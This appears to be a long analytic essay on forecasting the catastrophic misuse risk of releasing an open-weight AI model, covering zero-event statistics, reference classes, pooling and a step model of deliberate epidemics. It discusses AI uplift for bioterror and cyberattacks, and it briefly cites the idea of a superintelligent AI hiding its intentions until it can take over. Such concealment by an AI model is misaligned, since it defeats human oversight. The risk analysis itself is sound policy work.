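Supporters of open models can point to earlier warnings about harms that mostly didn't happen. Many people mocked OpenAI for treating GPT-2 as dangerous, and the large volume of machine-written propaganda that some expected from it never appeared. Days after the LLaMA leak, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that it would not cause a wave of disinformation, because writing propaganda was already easy and the hard part is getting people to see and believe it. The evidence since then mostly supports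 them. In July 2025 *Beyond the Binary*, which favours restrictions on the most dangerous models, acknowledged that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse.

This argument is strong for harms that consist mainly of producing text. Critics overestimated those harms several times, for a reason that Kapoor and Narayanan had identified in advance, so the next such warning deserves a low probability unless it explains what has changed. The argument does not apply to sexual imagery, where the warnings were correct, and it applies only partly to catastrophic cyberattacks and epidemics, because many of those warnings concerned future models.

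The number of releases is also too small to rule out a substantial risk. If none of the eighteen key releases in Lambert's timeline has led to a catastrophe, the chance that a given release leads to one could still be as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level.

Even that calculation assumes that the eighteen releases were equally dangerous. If fifteen of them were too weak to help with an attack at all, their harmlessness was guaranteed and provides no information. The evidence would then be only three harmless releases, which would be compatible with a risk of up to 63% each.

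Open models have become far more capable since GPT-2, which tended to become incoherent within a page. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open model from December 2025, would have won a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. For the cyber question, a forecaster should probably count only GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and later open models, which can find and exploit flaws with little help. These models have been available for about half a year. Even if none of them has contributed to a billion-dollar incident, that record is compatible with a rate of up to six a year, so it hardly constrains the forecast.

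The same break occurred within the best-documented harm. At the end of 2024, a forecaster with two years of data on still images and a count of 13 videos would have had little reason to expect 3,443 videos the next year. The number rose because the tools had become good enough to satisfy an interest in video that offenders already had.

Defenders get stronger models too, as Hugging Face did, so the old rate could now be too high or too low. A forecaster can more safely apply the past speed of uptake to M. People made sexual images with Stable Diffusion within days, researchers built ransomware around gpt-oss within three weeks, and LameHug used a coding model that was eight months old. If M makes some harmful act newly feasible on an ordinary computer, the first attempts will probably come well within the first year, whether or not anyone detects them.

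## How far the estimate moves with the class

To compare the five technologies, a forecaster needs to divide the number of harms in each record by some measure of exposure. Most cells in the table below are marked "no bearing" because the older technology didn't make any of the steps towards the harm in question easier.

| Class | Abusive imagery | Cyber incidents over $1 billion | Deliberate epidemics killing 10,000 |
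|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific software | no bearing | no bearing | 0 in 55 years |
| Public cryptography | no bearing | at least 1 in 35 years | no bearing |
| Exploit code | no bearing | at least 2 from 3,164 flaws with public exploits; 1 from 3 famous leaks | no bearing |
| Gene synthesis | no bearing | no bearing | 0 in the 24 years since the poliovirus paper |
| Earlier open AI models | 6 reports per million people in 2025, about 12 in 2026, for all tools | none known from 18 key releases | none known from 18 key releases |

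All of these are counts of total harm, and the marginal figures would be lower wherever attackers had substitutes.

The three zeros in the last column all reflect the fact that nobody is known to have started such an epidemic by any means. The classes differ only in the date from which they count years without one, so citing the zeros as separate evidence counts the same fact three times. The cyber column has a similar overlap, since NotPetya encrypted its victims' files and could count under cryptography as well as exploit code.

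### The arithmetic of empty records

Suppose that each of *n* releases has the same chance *p* of leading to a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that all of them turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and it works out at about

3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered this formula as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single complication. They recommend it for *n* above 30. With eighteen harmless releases it gives 16.7%, slightly more than the exact figure of 15.3%. For a record of *T* years the bound is 3/*T* events a year.

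A bound is the highest rate that fits the record tolerably well, so it is usually far above a sensible estimate. To get an estimate, the forecaster has to assume something about *p* before looking at the record, which statisticians call a prior. In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials without an event, this puts the chance of one on the next trial at

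1/(*n* + 2).

For events spread over time, a common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half an event to the record. After *T* years without an event, it gives an estimate of 0.5/*T* events a year. For thirty such years, the estimate is 0.017 events a year, with an upper bound of 0.1. The best guess for the chance of an event in the next five years is then 8%, with an upper bound of 39%.

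The bound is six times the Jeffreys estimate, however long the record. Freitas-Groff ran a similar calculation on inventions that once seemed to threaten human extinction, none of which has caused it. His estimates for a new invention of this kind average 3.9% over fifty years. He also calculated the highest rates at which the clean record would still be at least 1% likely, and those average 31%.

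People often choose priors like these because they look neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that they aren't neutral when no events have been observed. After ten harmless trials, priors that statisticians consider uninformative put the 95% upper limit on *p* anywhere from almost zero to 24%. Laplace's prior also gives even odds that *p* is above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a drug's side effects or an open model.

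One of their examples is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. Someone who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure it is less than five times as risky, gets an upper bound of 0.11% and an estimate of 0.022% from the same data.

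Winkler and his co-authors conclude that analysts should put everything they know into the prior. This is good advice, but for an open model it brings back the reference class problem, because somebody has to choose which older technology should inform the prior, as the old contrast agent did.

They also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby in a trial to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 others had correctly tested negative. The chance that she had the disorder was about 5% using the best estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but under 2% using the upper bound, which would have made her parents less worried than they should have been.

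The same mistake can occur in forecasts of marginal risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic will be 6% once M is available. If the risk without M is taken to be 5.4%, the upper bound from 56 years without an event, the release appears to add only 0.6 percentage points. If it is taken to be the Jeffreys estimate of 0.9%, the release appears to add 5.1 points. An analyst should therefore never compare a bound for one class with an estimate for another. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that the pessimism in such bounds compounds when people combine several of them.

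### Counting by years or by releases

Suppose developers have released 1,000 models over three years without a disaster, and will release another 1,000 next year. If we count by year, the upper bound is 3/3, or one disaster next year. If we count by release, it is 3/1,000 per model, or three disasters next year. The two methods agree only if the pace of release stays constant. With 333 new models next year, both would give an upper bound of about one disaster.

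The better unit depends on what limits the harm. If every release is another chance for something dangerous to get out, the forecaster should count releases. If only a few people want to do the harm and each of them needs just one good model, many more models add little risk, and the forecaster should count years. The second case seems closer to the truth for epidemics. Neither unit accounts for next year's models being more capable than past ones.

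For known threats to humanity's survival, such as asteroids, Freitas-Groff's average estimate of the chance of extinction is 0.005% over fifty years but 0.12% per occurrence, more than twenty times as high. Both figures can be right, since most such threats won't occur in the next fifty years. But readers could judge the danger very differently depending on which figure they saw.

### The forecasts side by side

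The next table gives forecasts for M based on the counts. For classes counted in years, the yearly rate *r* is the observed rate, or the Jeffreys estimate where the record is empty, and the five-year chance is 1 − e^(−5*r*). The forecasts for AI releases use Laplace's rule. The upper bounds apply only to empty records.

| Class | Counted over | Forecast for M | 95% upper bound | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
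| **Imagery: victims per million in the first year** | | | | |
| Earlier open AI models | inhabitants | 12 for all tools, 1.2 for M | – | count of reports; M's share of a tenth is a judgement |
| **Cyber incident: chance in five years** | | | | |
| Public cryptography | years since 1991 | 13% | – | count |
| Exploit code | one public exploit | 0.06% | – | count |
| Exploit code | 100 exploits made with M | 6% | – | count; the 100 is a judgement |
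| Exploit code | famous leaks | 33% | – | count from a hand-picked sample |
| Earlier open AI models | 18 key releases | 5% | 15% | empty record |
| Earlier open AI models | 4 capable releases since June 2026 | 17% | 53% | empty record; "capable" is a judgement |
| **Deliberate epidemic: chance in five years** | | | | |
| Scientific software | years since 1971 | 4% | 24% | empty record |
| Gene synthesis | years since 2002 | 10% | 46% | empty record |
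| Earlier open AI models | 18 key releases | 5% | 15% | empty record |
| Righetti's model of lone attackers | steps of an attack | 0.7% without AI, 5% with it | – | judgement |

Imagery has only one relevant class, so the forecast depends mainly on M's market share. If M made half of the images instead of a tenth, the forecast would be 6 per million.

For the cyber question, the widest gap is within a single class, which gives 0.06% when counted by exploit and 33% when counted by leak. Cryptography gives 13%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many working exploits M would give attackers. If each is as dangerous as the average public exploit, the chance is 6% with 100 exploits and 47% with 1,000. That average comes from a period when most exploits were for flaws hardly anyone could profit from, and M's users would presumably target more profitable flaws.

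The rows for earlier AI releases are the least reliable. Eighteen harmless releases give 5% for a billion-dollar cyber incident and 5% for an epidemic, and they would also give 5% for an epidemic that killed a billion people. The figure is the same for any harm that hasn't happened, so it mostly reflects Laplace's assumption. The releases are also incomplete trials, because the oldest dates from February 2023 and none has yet been public for the full five years.

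The epidemic forecasts differ because they start counting quiet years at different dates. Starting in 1971 gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.9% a year, and starting in 2002 gives 2.1%. Starting in June 2026, when open models first became good at finding and exploiting software flaws, gives one epidemic a year. That last figure isn't credible. A shorter record contains less evidence of safety, so the estimate depends more on the prior, which doesn't reflect how hard it is to make a virus. Righetti's figures do reflect that difficulty, and they are lower than the others unless AI can teach laboratory skills. For this question, the quiet years are more useful for setting an upper limit on other people's estimates than for producing new ones.

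### Why a median of zero is little comfort

Scott Alexander relied on the median to estimate the size of the harm, noting that the typical non-state biological attack has killed nobody. The list he used gives a death toll for eight incidents. Six of the tolls are zero, one is five (the anthrax letters of 2001), and one is 200, from unconfirmed reports that the Polish resistance infected German soldiers during the Second World War. The median is zero and the mean is 26, but without the Polish case the mean falls to 0.7.

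Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when rare, enormous cases make up much of the total. Imagine 200 attacks, of which 150 kill nobody, 49 kill two people each and one starts a pandemic that kills a million:

- The median number of deaths is zero.
- The mean is just over 5,000.
- A historian who has seen only 50 attacks of this kind has a 78% chance of having missed the pandemic, and would put the mean at about half a death.

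The historian's average would be about 10,000 times too low, even with no errors in the records. More data of the same kind would not help much until the pandemic happened. The tail is a little better known for cyber incidents, because the data include NotPetya.

### Whether small disasters would come first

Alexander's case rests on the order of events as well as the median. In Astral Codex Ten he argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would then kill two, and the government would panic and ban open models long before anyone could wipe out a town. His general theory is that voters resent paying to prepare for a disaster but accept almost anything after a small one, as they did after 11 September. He concludes that campaigners should save their influence for dangers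 that would give no such warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

He raises the main objection himself, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that even if attacks didn't become more frequent, AI-assisted hacking would alarm people enough.

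The record of biological attacks gives some idea of how serious the objection is. START counts about 0.8 attacks or attempts a year. If the dangerous interval lasts one year, the chance of no attack during it is e^(−0.8), or 45%. If AI doubles the number of attacks, the chance drops to 20%, but it returns to 45% if the interval is only six months. These figures overstate the chance of a warning, because the attack would also have to involve AI and investigators would have to find that out. The argument therefore depends heavily on Alexander's hope that hacking will raise the alarm.

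Attacks also may not get deadlier by smooth doublings, because the step from anthrax to a contagious virus is a change of weapon. An attacker who makes the virus may kill millions, but a failed attempt kills nobody. A further difficulty, specific to open weights, is that a ban after the first small attack would stop later releases but leave M on thousands of private computers.

Abusive imagery also tests Alexander's political theory, with mixed results. As the theory predicts, thousands of small harms came first and Britain responded, but its law targeted models designed for making abuse images and left general-purpose open image models legal. For the test questions, Alexander's argument is therefore a reason to expect fewer dangerous successors to M in the later years of the window, but a much weaker reason to lower the forecast for M itself.

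### Harms that are missing from the record

Correcting a count for under-reporting changes nothing when the count is zero, but the upper bound still has to rise. If investigators would recognise a share *v* of the events, the bound becomes

3/(*vT*).

Suppose investigators would identify only half of all deliberate epidemics as deliberate. The 56 years without an identified case would then count as 28, and the upper bound would rise from 5.4% to 10.7% a year. The damage from a cyberattack is usually obvious, but it is usually harder to tell which model was used. If investigators could trace only one in ten of the incidents involving open models to those models, the half-year since GLM-5.2 came out would count as about eighteen days of observation.

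Some harms are missing because they haven't happened yet. Nassim Taleb uses the name "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet, for the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst past case. This is a mistake even if all biological attacks come from one unchanging distribution. In that case, ignoring ties, the next attack has a 1 in 29 chance of being worse than all 28 on START's list, and there is an even chance that at least one of the next 28 will be. If attackers are getting better tools, both chances are higher.

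Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a remedy that combines storytelling with insurance. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their procedure is meant to move events from the last group into the second:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario of one catastrophe, including who does what and where somebody could have stopped it.
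2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the scenario is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have really happened.
4. The agency adds the two sets of estimates together, publishes the result with the scenario, and starts on the next one.

In this model, a scenario that occurs at a rate of λ per year and costs ξ on average contributes λξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who studies only history has probability π of thinking of the scenario, and so misses (1 − π)λξ on average. For example, five scenarios, each with a 0.2% chance per year and a cost of $50 billion, add $500 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who would have thought of only one of the five misses $400 million of that.

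The model measures the historical analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimates, so this result shows only that leaving out a risk lowers the total, which is true by definition. It doesn't show that the underwriters' figures are right. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined catastrophe provides no reality check. They add that if the underwriters are as frightened as the storytellers, the process can set off a false alarm that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided. Their safeguard is to keep the two groups apart so that the underwriters can call a gripping story nearly impossible. This works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme.

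The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme is a working model for this procedure. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the government to do the same for AI. They report that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond and that the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

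But the Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses, not probabilities, so its experience doesn't help forecasters with the harder half of their task. The chance of a caesium bomb on a particular corner at a particular hour is practically zero, and each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less likely. An underwriter therefore has to decide how broad a range of similar attacks the scenario represents, which is the reference class problem again. *Dark Speculation* concedes that publishing the scenarios could also give attackers ideas.

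For M, the exercise is still worth doing on a small scale, and the forecaster can check it against the 56 years without a deliberate epidemic. Suppose a panel writes twenty different scenarios for a deliberate epidemic caused without any help from AI, and gives each a 1% chance per year. Together they imply about 0.2 epidemics a year, and at that rate the chance of 56 years without one would be roughly 1 in 70,000. The panel has clearly overestimated, by a factor of nearly four even if the true rate is at its upper bound. Scenarios that involve M can't be checked this way, but if the same people wrote them and assigned their probabilities, the forecaster has good reason to lower those probabilities as well.

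## Combining classes by weighting and by steps

The forecasts for a billion-dollar cyber incident ranged from 0.06% to 33%, and anyone deciding about a release will want one number. A forecaster can take a weighted average of the forecasts from each class. This works best when the classes contain real cases of the harm and resemble the model as a whole. Alternatively, the forecaster can split the harm into steps and estimate each step from the class that fits it best. This suits the epidemic question, because no class contains a deliberate epidemic but several contain evidence about some of the steps toward one.

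### Two ways to average

Suppose that four invented classes put the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 10%. The *linear average* multiplies each probability by the weight of its class and adds up the results:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. Equal weights of 25% give 2.6%.

The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). It then raises the odds to the power of their weights and multiplies them:

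*o* = *o*₁^(*w*₁) × *o*₂^(*w*₂) × … × *o*ₙ^(*w*ₙ).

The odds for the four classes are about 0.0001, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.11. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the fourth root of their product, or 0.0024, which is a probability of 0.24%. The linear average is eleven times as high.

The linear average is correct if exactly one of the classes describes the new case and each weight is the probability that its class is the right one. A 25% chance that the new case belongs to the dangerous class, whose figure is 10%, adds 2.5 percentage points to the forecast, however safe the other classes are. The geometric mean makes sense if all four figures are rough measurements of the same odds, some too high and some too low by similar factors, so that the errors cancel. On that assumption, the 10% figure is probably a large overestimate.

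Reference classes are usually closer to competing accounts of what an open model will be like than to separate measurements of one thing. Exploit code and cryptography are an example. The geometric mean is better suited to merging the views of several people who have studied the same evidence.

A single overconfident optimist can pull the geometric mean down. Replacing the 0.01% with one in a billion lowers it from 0.24% to 0.014%, while the linear average stays at 2.6%. A class with a probability of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The weakness of the linear average is that it depends almost entirely on the class with the highest probability. Cutting that class's weight from 25% to 5%, and splitting the rest equally among the other classes, lowers the linear average from 2.6% to 0.63%.

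The weight of the highest class therefore deserves the most thought, and sometimes the record can help to set it. If the yearly chance were 10%, the probability of ten years without a disaster would be only 35%, compared with 97% or more for the other three classes. By Bayes' rule, ten such years cut the 10% class's weight from 25% to about 11%, and the linear average to 1.2%. Thirty such years would cut the average to 0.28%. But this correction is valid only for years in which the same conditions held, so years before the release of M provide no evidence about a rate that depends on M.

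### Weighting by similarity

A natural way to choose weights is to rate how similar each class is to the new case and divide each rating by the total:

*w*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ/(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

The best evidence that similarity ratings can help comes from business. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests. In a study of private-equity investments, forming a whole reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker. In an exercise of this kind described in McKinsey Quarterly, investors first planned an investment step by step, expecting a median return of about 50%, and then had to compare it with categories of similar investments.

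In the other test, a method that combined a reference class with similarity ratings forecast film revenues better than regression models did. In the transcript of McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Dan Lovallo says that he and Colin Camerer chose 40 earlier films by genre, actors and story line. People who had seen only a poster and a short description rated how similar each one was to the new film. Adding their ratings to the usual variables, such as the budget, reduced the average error to 25%. The head of a studio told Lovallo that his own forecasts were off by 100% on average, and that he compared a new film with only one or two earlier films. He still rejected the method, because he didn't want a record showing that he should have chosen other films.

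Using more cases can improve a forecast more than using greater detail about each one. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* describes a model that predicts a company's profits from what happened to the companies with the most similar past profits. On data from 1979 to 1995, the model's errors were smallest when it matched companies on only two years of profits but used 90 matches.

Forecasters of open releases can't copy this success directly, because nobody can check whether a similarity rating of seven out of ten for exploit code improves a forecast of a rare disaster. Researchers can test such ratings on films and companies because every film has a revenue and every company has a profit or loss. For M, similarity weights are mainly a way to write down a judgement so that others can dispute it.

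They can still be used for the cyber question. The earlier scoring of features put exploit code at a distance of 2 from M, and cryptography and earlier AI models at a distance of 3. One simple option is to weight each class in proportion to 1/(1 + distance), which gives weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The table combines each of the three forecasts from exploit code with the five-year forecasts of 13% from cryptography and 17% from the four most capable AI releases.

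| How exploit code is counted | Its forecast | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public exploit | 0.06% | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| 100 exploits made with M | 6% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Famous leaks | 33% | 22% | 21% |

When the classes roughly agree, as in the last two rows, the choice of rule hardly matters. The choice of exposure unit for exploit code matters more, because it can double the answer under either rule. Weighting can't correct for overlaps between classes, such as NotPetya, which is counted under both exploit code and cryptography.

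### Partial pooling

An average takes each class's rate at face value, even if it comes from a single event. Partial pooling pulls each rate towards the average of all the classes, most strongly where data are few. In its simplest form, which works with the logarithms of the rates, the new estimate for a class is

(1 − *B*) × its own rate + *B* × the average rate, where *B* = *s*²/(*s*² + τ²).

Here *s* is the standard error of the class's own rate and τ is the spread of the true rates across classes. Statisticians usually estimate the whole model at once from the counts, which also lets them include classes with no events.

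Suppose the 10% in the invented example comes from one event in ten years. Its standard error is about 0.43 on a scale where 1 means a factor of ten. The spread across the four classes is 1.25, or a factor of about 18, so *B* is only 0.11 and the estimate falls from 10% to 6.7%. If classes typically differed by just a factor of two, *B* would be 0.68 and the estimate would fall to 0.8%. Partial pooling therefore helps most with groups that are fairly alike, such as the exploitation rates of flaws in different vendors' programs, and least with classes as different as ciphers and synthetic DNA.

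The same statistical model can predict the rate of a class that nobody has observed yet, and a new kind of AI model may be such a class. A normal curve fitted to the logarithms of the four rates is centred on 0.23%, but 95% of it lies between about 0.001% and 66%, so the four classes barely constrain the rate of a fifth.

Even that range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the centre and spread were known. With only four data points, allowing for uncertainty in both moves the lower limit to about one in 12 million and the upper limit above 100%, which is impossible. Using odds instead of probabilities would keep the upper limit below 100%, but the range would still be uninformative. The model also assumes that the classes are random draws from a larger population, but the forecaster picked them.

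### Leaving out one class at a time

Anyone who reports a pooled forecast should also report how it changes when each class is left out in turn. The results for the four invented classes with equal weights are as follows.

| Class left out | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 0.24% |
| 0.01% | 3.5% | 0.69% |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.32% |
| 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.22% |
| 10% | 0.14% | 0.07% |

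Leaving out the highest class cuts the linear average by a factor of 19, while leaving out any other class changes it by about a third. The table shows that the argument is about whether the 10% class belongs in the forecast. The geometric mean depends less on any single class, but leaving one out can still raise or lower it by a factor of about three.

The check can't reveal a class the forecaster never thought of. Someone who suspects the list is incomplete could give 10% of the weight to an unnamed class, but would have to guess its rate. In the McKinsey interview, Lovallo recommends that everyone involved agree on the cases before seeing the result. They should also agree on the weights and the pooling rule beforehand, since someone who tried both pooling rules first could pick the answer they preferred.

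### Splitting an epidemic into steps

None of the classes contains a deliberate epidemic, and weighting whole classes cannot make up for that. Righetti instead multiplies six factors, each with its own evidence. His model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and it counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years.

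He estimates four of the factors separately for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. Arrows in the table show what changes if AI crosses two thresholds. AI crosses the first if, in a randomised trial, it enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It crosses the second if it helps science graduates write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

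| Factor | Main evidence | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and the money | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | Expert forecasts, error rates in other skilled work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | Weapons plots, other terrorism, robberies | 65% | 26% | 26% |
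| Serious attempts per million person-years | Weapons cases, other violence, beliefs, a survey | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Virology literature, expert interviews | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | Natural epidemics | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The first three rows put the number of capable people at 19,500 biologists, 52,000 science graduates and 26,000 others. Multiplying each group by its attempt rate gives 0.0059, 0.0016 and 0.0003 attempts a year, or 0.0077 in total. A fifth of attempts become epidemics, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. With the AI figures, the same calculation gives 0.056 attempts a year and a 1.1% chance.

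Righetti's own results come from simulations that draw each factor from a range. He estimates a yearly chance of 0.15% without AI help (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). AI help raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000. He also considers AI that helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, which raises the yearly chance to 1.3% and quadruples the deaths if an epidemic starts.

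Without AI, biologists make up a fifth of the capable people but account for about three-quarters of the estimated risk. With AI, biologists account for about 20% of the risk and science graduates for about 60%. Part of the increase in risk depends on Righetti's assumption about motives, which is that attempts by people other than biologists would become twice as common once people knew that AI could help. Without that doubling, the estimate with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

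The model's tables are inconsistent. The summary table labels the third factor as the share who would be caught, but the calculations use it as the share who succeed. The summary table also gives 67%, 33% and 33% where the detailed table has 65%, 26% and 26%, and the accompanying text mentions 50% for novices. Multiplying out the summary table gives 152,000 capable people, but the total printed beneath it is 89,000. The chance of an epidemic hardly changes, at 0.17%, because most of the extra people belong to groups that rarely make an attempt.

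A forecaster should also decide whether to report the median of a range or its mean. If several yearly rates are possible, the chance of an event in a given year is their mean, which is well above the median when the range is skewed toward high values. If 0.15% is the median of a roughly lognormal range (one whose logarithms follow a normal curve), the mean is about 0.35%. With AI help, the mean is about 2.6%. Righetti gives 2,000 "expected" deaths a year without AI but elsewhere calls this figure a median, in which case the mean would be about 8,000.

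### Estimating how long people persist

The laboratory factor contains a smaller forecast with its own reference classes. Making a virus takes months of practice, so success depends on how long an attacker keeps trying. Righetti looked at bomb plots and biological plots, a survey, and ordinary tests of willpower such as diets and New Year's resolutions. He settled on the rule that, of those who put in at least one month, the share still trying after *t* months is about 1/*t*, or a third after three months and a twelfth after a year.

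In the survey, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Few people persist for a year, but those who do account for 63% of the expected successes. An AI model that let people learn in three months what now takes twelve would raise the risk a great deal, because four times as many people persist for three months as for twelve. A model that helped only the most patient attackers would raise it much less.

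Diets are a poor analogue for terrorism, and Righetti uses them only as a sanity check. His terrorist cases have problems too, because police arrests ended many of the plots, and people who gave up after a few weeks may never have entered the record.

### Choosing a class for intent

The attempt rate is the least certain factor. Righetti counts anyone who spends at least a month trying to cause an epidemic, and compares four kinds of evidence. The last column shows how many attempts a year each would imply if 100,000 people could make a virus.

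| Evidence | Attempts per million person-years | Attempts a year by 100,000 capable people |
|---|---|---|
| Past pursuit of biological and similar weapons | about 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Other violence, mainly plots against US presidents | about 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Extreme beliefs, and how often people act on them | 0.00002 to 0.01 | 0.000002 to 0.001 |
| Survey of specialists and forecasters | up to 100 | up to 10 |

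The first and last rows differ by a factor of 10,000, although they concern the same step of the same attack. Splitting a harm into steps therefore leaves the reference class problem in place, but shows which step the disagreement is about.

The figure for other violence is probably a mistake. The main table gives 32 plots against presidents per 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million. The appendix lists the same 32 plots but gives a rate of one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because about 175 million American adults over nearly eighty years is about 14 billion person-years. The correct rate is about 0.0025 per million person-years, which is lower than the rate from weapons cases.

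The weapons figure is better supported. The appendix starts from 13 people who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, assumes that half had a degree, and divides by 21 million science graduates over thirty years, which gives 0.01 per million. The estimate is still a judgement, because few of these people can have wanted an epidemic, while other plots may never have come to light. A narrower count by the researcher Rose Hadshar, limited to those who might have chosen a pandemic virus if they could have made one, gives about 0.002 per million.

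The survey's highest figures are not credible. Ten capable attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, would mean two deliberate epidemics a year. If 100,000 people had been capable throughout the 24 years since the poliovirus paper, the absence of such an epidemic would rule out attempt rates above about 6 per million at the 95% level. Righetti sensibly treats the survey as an upper bound and gives it little weight. A linear average of the survey's rate and the two rates listed above it would be 33 per million, almost all of it from the survey.

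He ends up with different rates in different places. The appendix concludes that the best guess for any one person is 1 in a billion a year, or 0.001 per million. The main model uses 0.03 for science graduates, which is thirty times as high. (The appendix also says that its rate implies one attempt every 25 years among 20 million people, when the answer is 50.)

This difference has little effect on the risk without AI but a large effect on the increase. If everyone except the biologists had the appendix's rate, the yearly chance without AI would be 0.12% instead of 0.15%. With AI, and with the same doubling of attempts, it would be 0.28% instead of 1.1%. The increase would therefore be about 0.16 percentage points instead of about 0.95. Since M would mostly help people who are not already experts, the attempt rate among such people is the estimate most worth debating.

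The rate for biologists, 0.3 per million, is no better supported, since none of the historical classes yields it. Righetti reasons that biologists are more likely to try because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. But four of the reviewers of his estimates thought technical education makes people less likely to turn to extremism, while two thought the opposite.

### When the steps are not independent

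Multiplying the probabilities of passing each step is correct only if each probability describes the people who passed the earlier steps. Suppose that 1% of would-be attackers are very able and have an 80% chance of passing each of two steps, one in the laboratory and one practical. The other 99% have a 0.2% chance of passing the laboratory step and a 20% chance of passing the practical step. The average chances are about 1% and 21%, and their product is 0.2%. But about 80% of those who pass the laboratory step belong to the able group, so the 21% average is too low for them. The true share who pass both steps is about 0.7%, more than three times the product of the averages.

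Righetti accepts this point, which several reviewers raised, and adjusts the practical success rate upwards by judgement instead of adding a formal correlation. One reviewer could not separate the laboratory and practical steps because "they are too intertwined". Another thought a gifted scientist might be terrible at keeping a plot secret, which would be a reason to adjust the rate downwards.

Ability and intent may also rise together, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. In Righetti's simulations, the typical toll stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one per million. If both rise, the toll exceeds 100,000. A trial that measures only laboratory skill would miss most of this combined effect.

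Long chains can also make a plan look less likely than it is, because people tend to hesitate to call any step nearly certain. If a forecaster sets each of five factors 20% too low, the product is 67% too low. Independent errors only partly cancel out, so if each of five factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be about twelve times too high or too low.

### What the reviewers thought

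Eleven people reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Six were specialists, including critics of alarm about biological weapons, and five were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each had about five hours to estimate the factors, see the model's result, and then give an overall forecast, which could differ from that result.

| Source | Yearly chance without AI help | Yearly chance with AI help |
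|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| The six specialists | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |
| Larger survey | 0.3% | about 2% |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had read his estimates and reasons first. They also disagreed with each other more than the medians show. On several factors, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The specialists were more sceptical about how far AI would spread the skill, and expected 350,000 capable people where Righetti expected 981,000.

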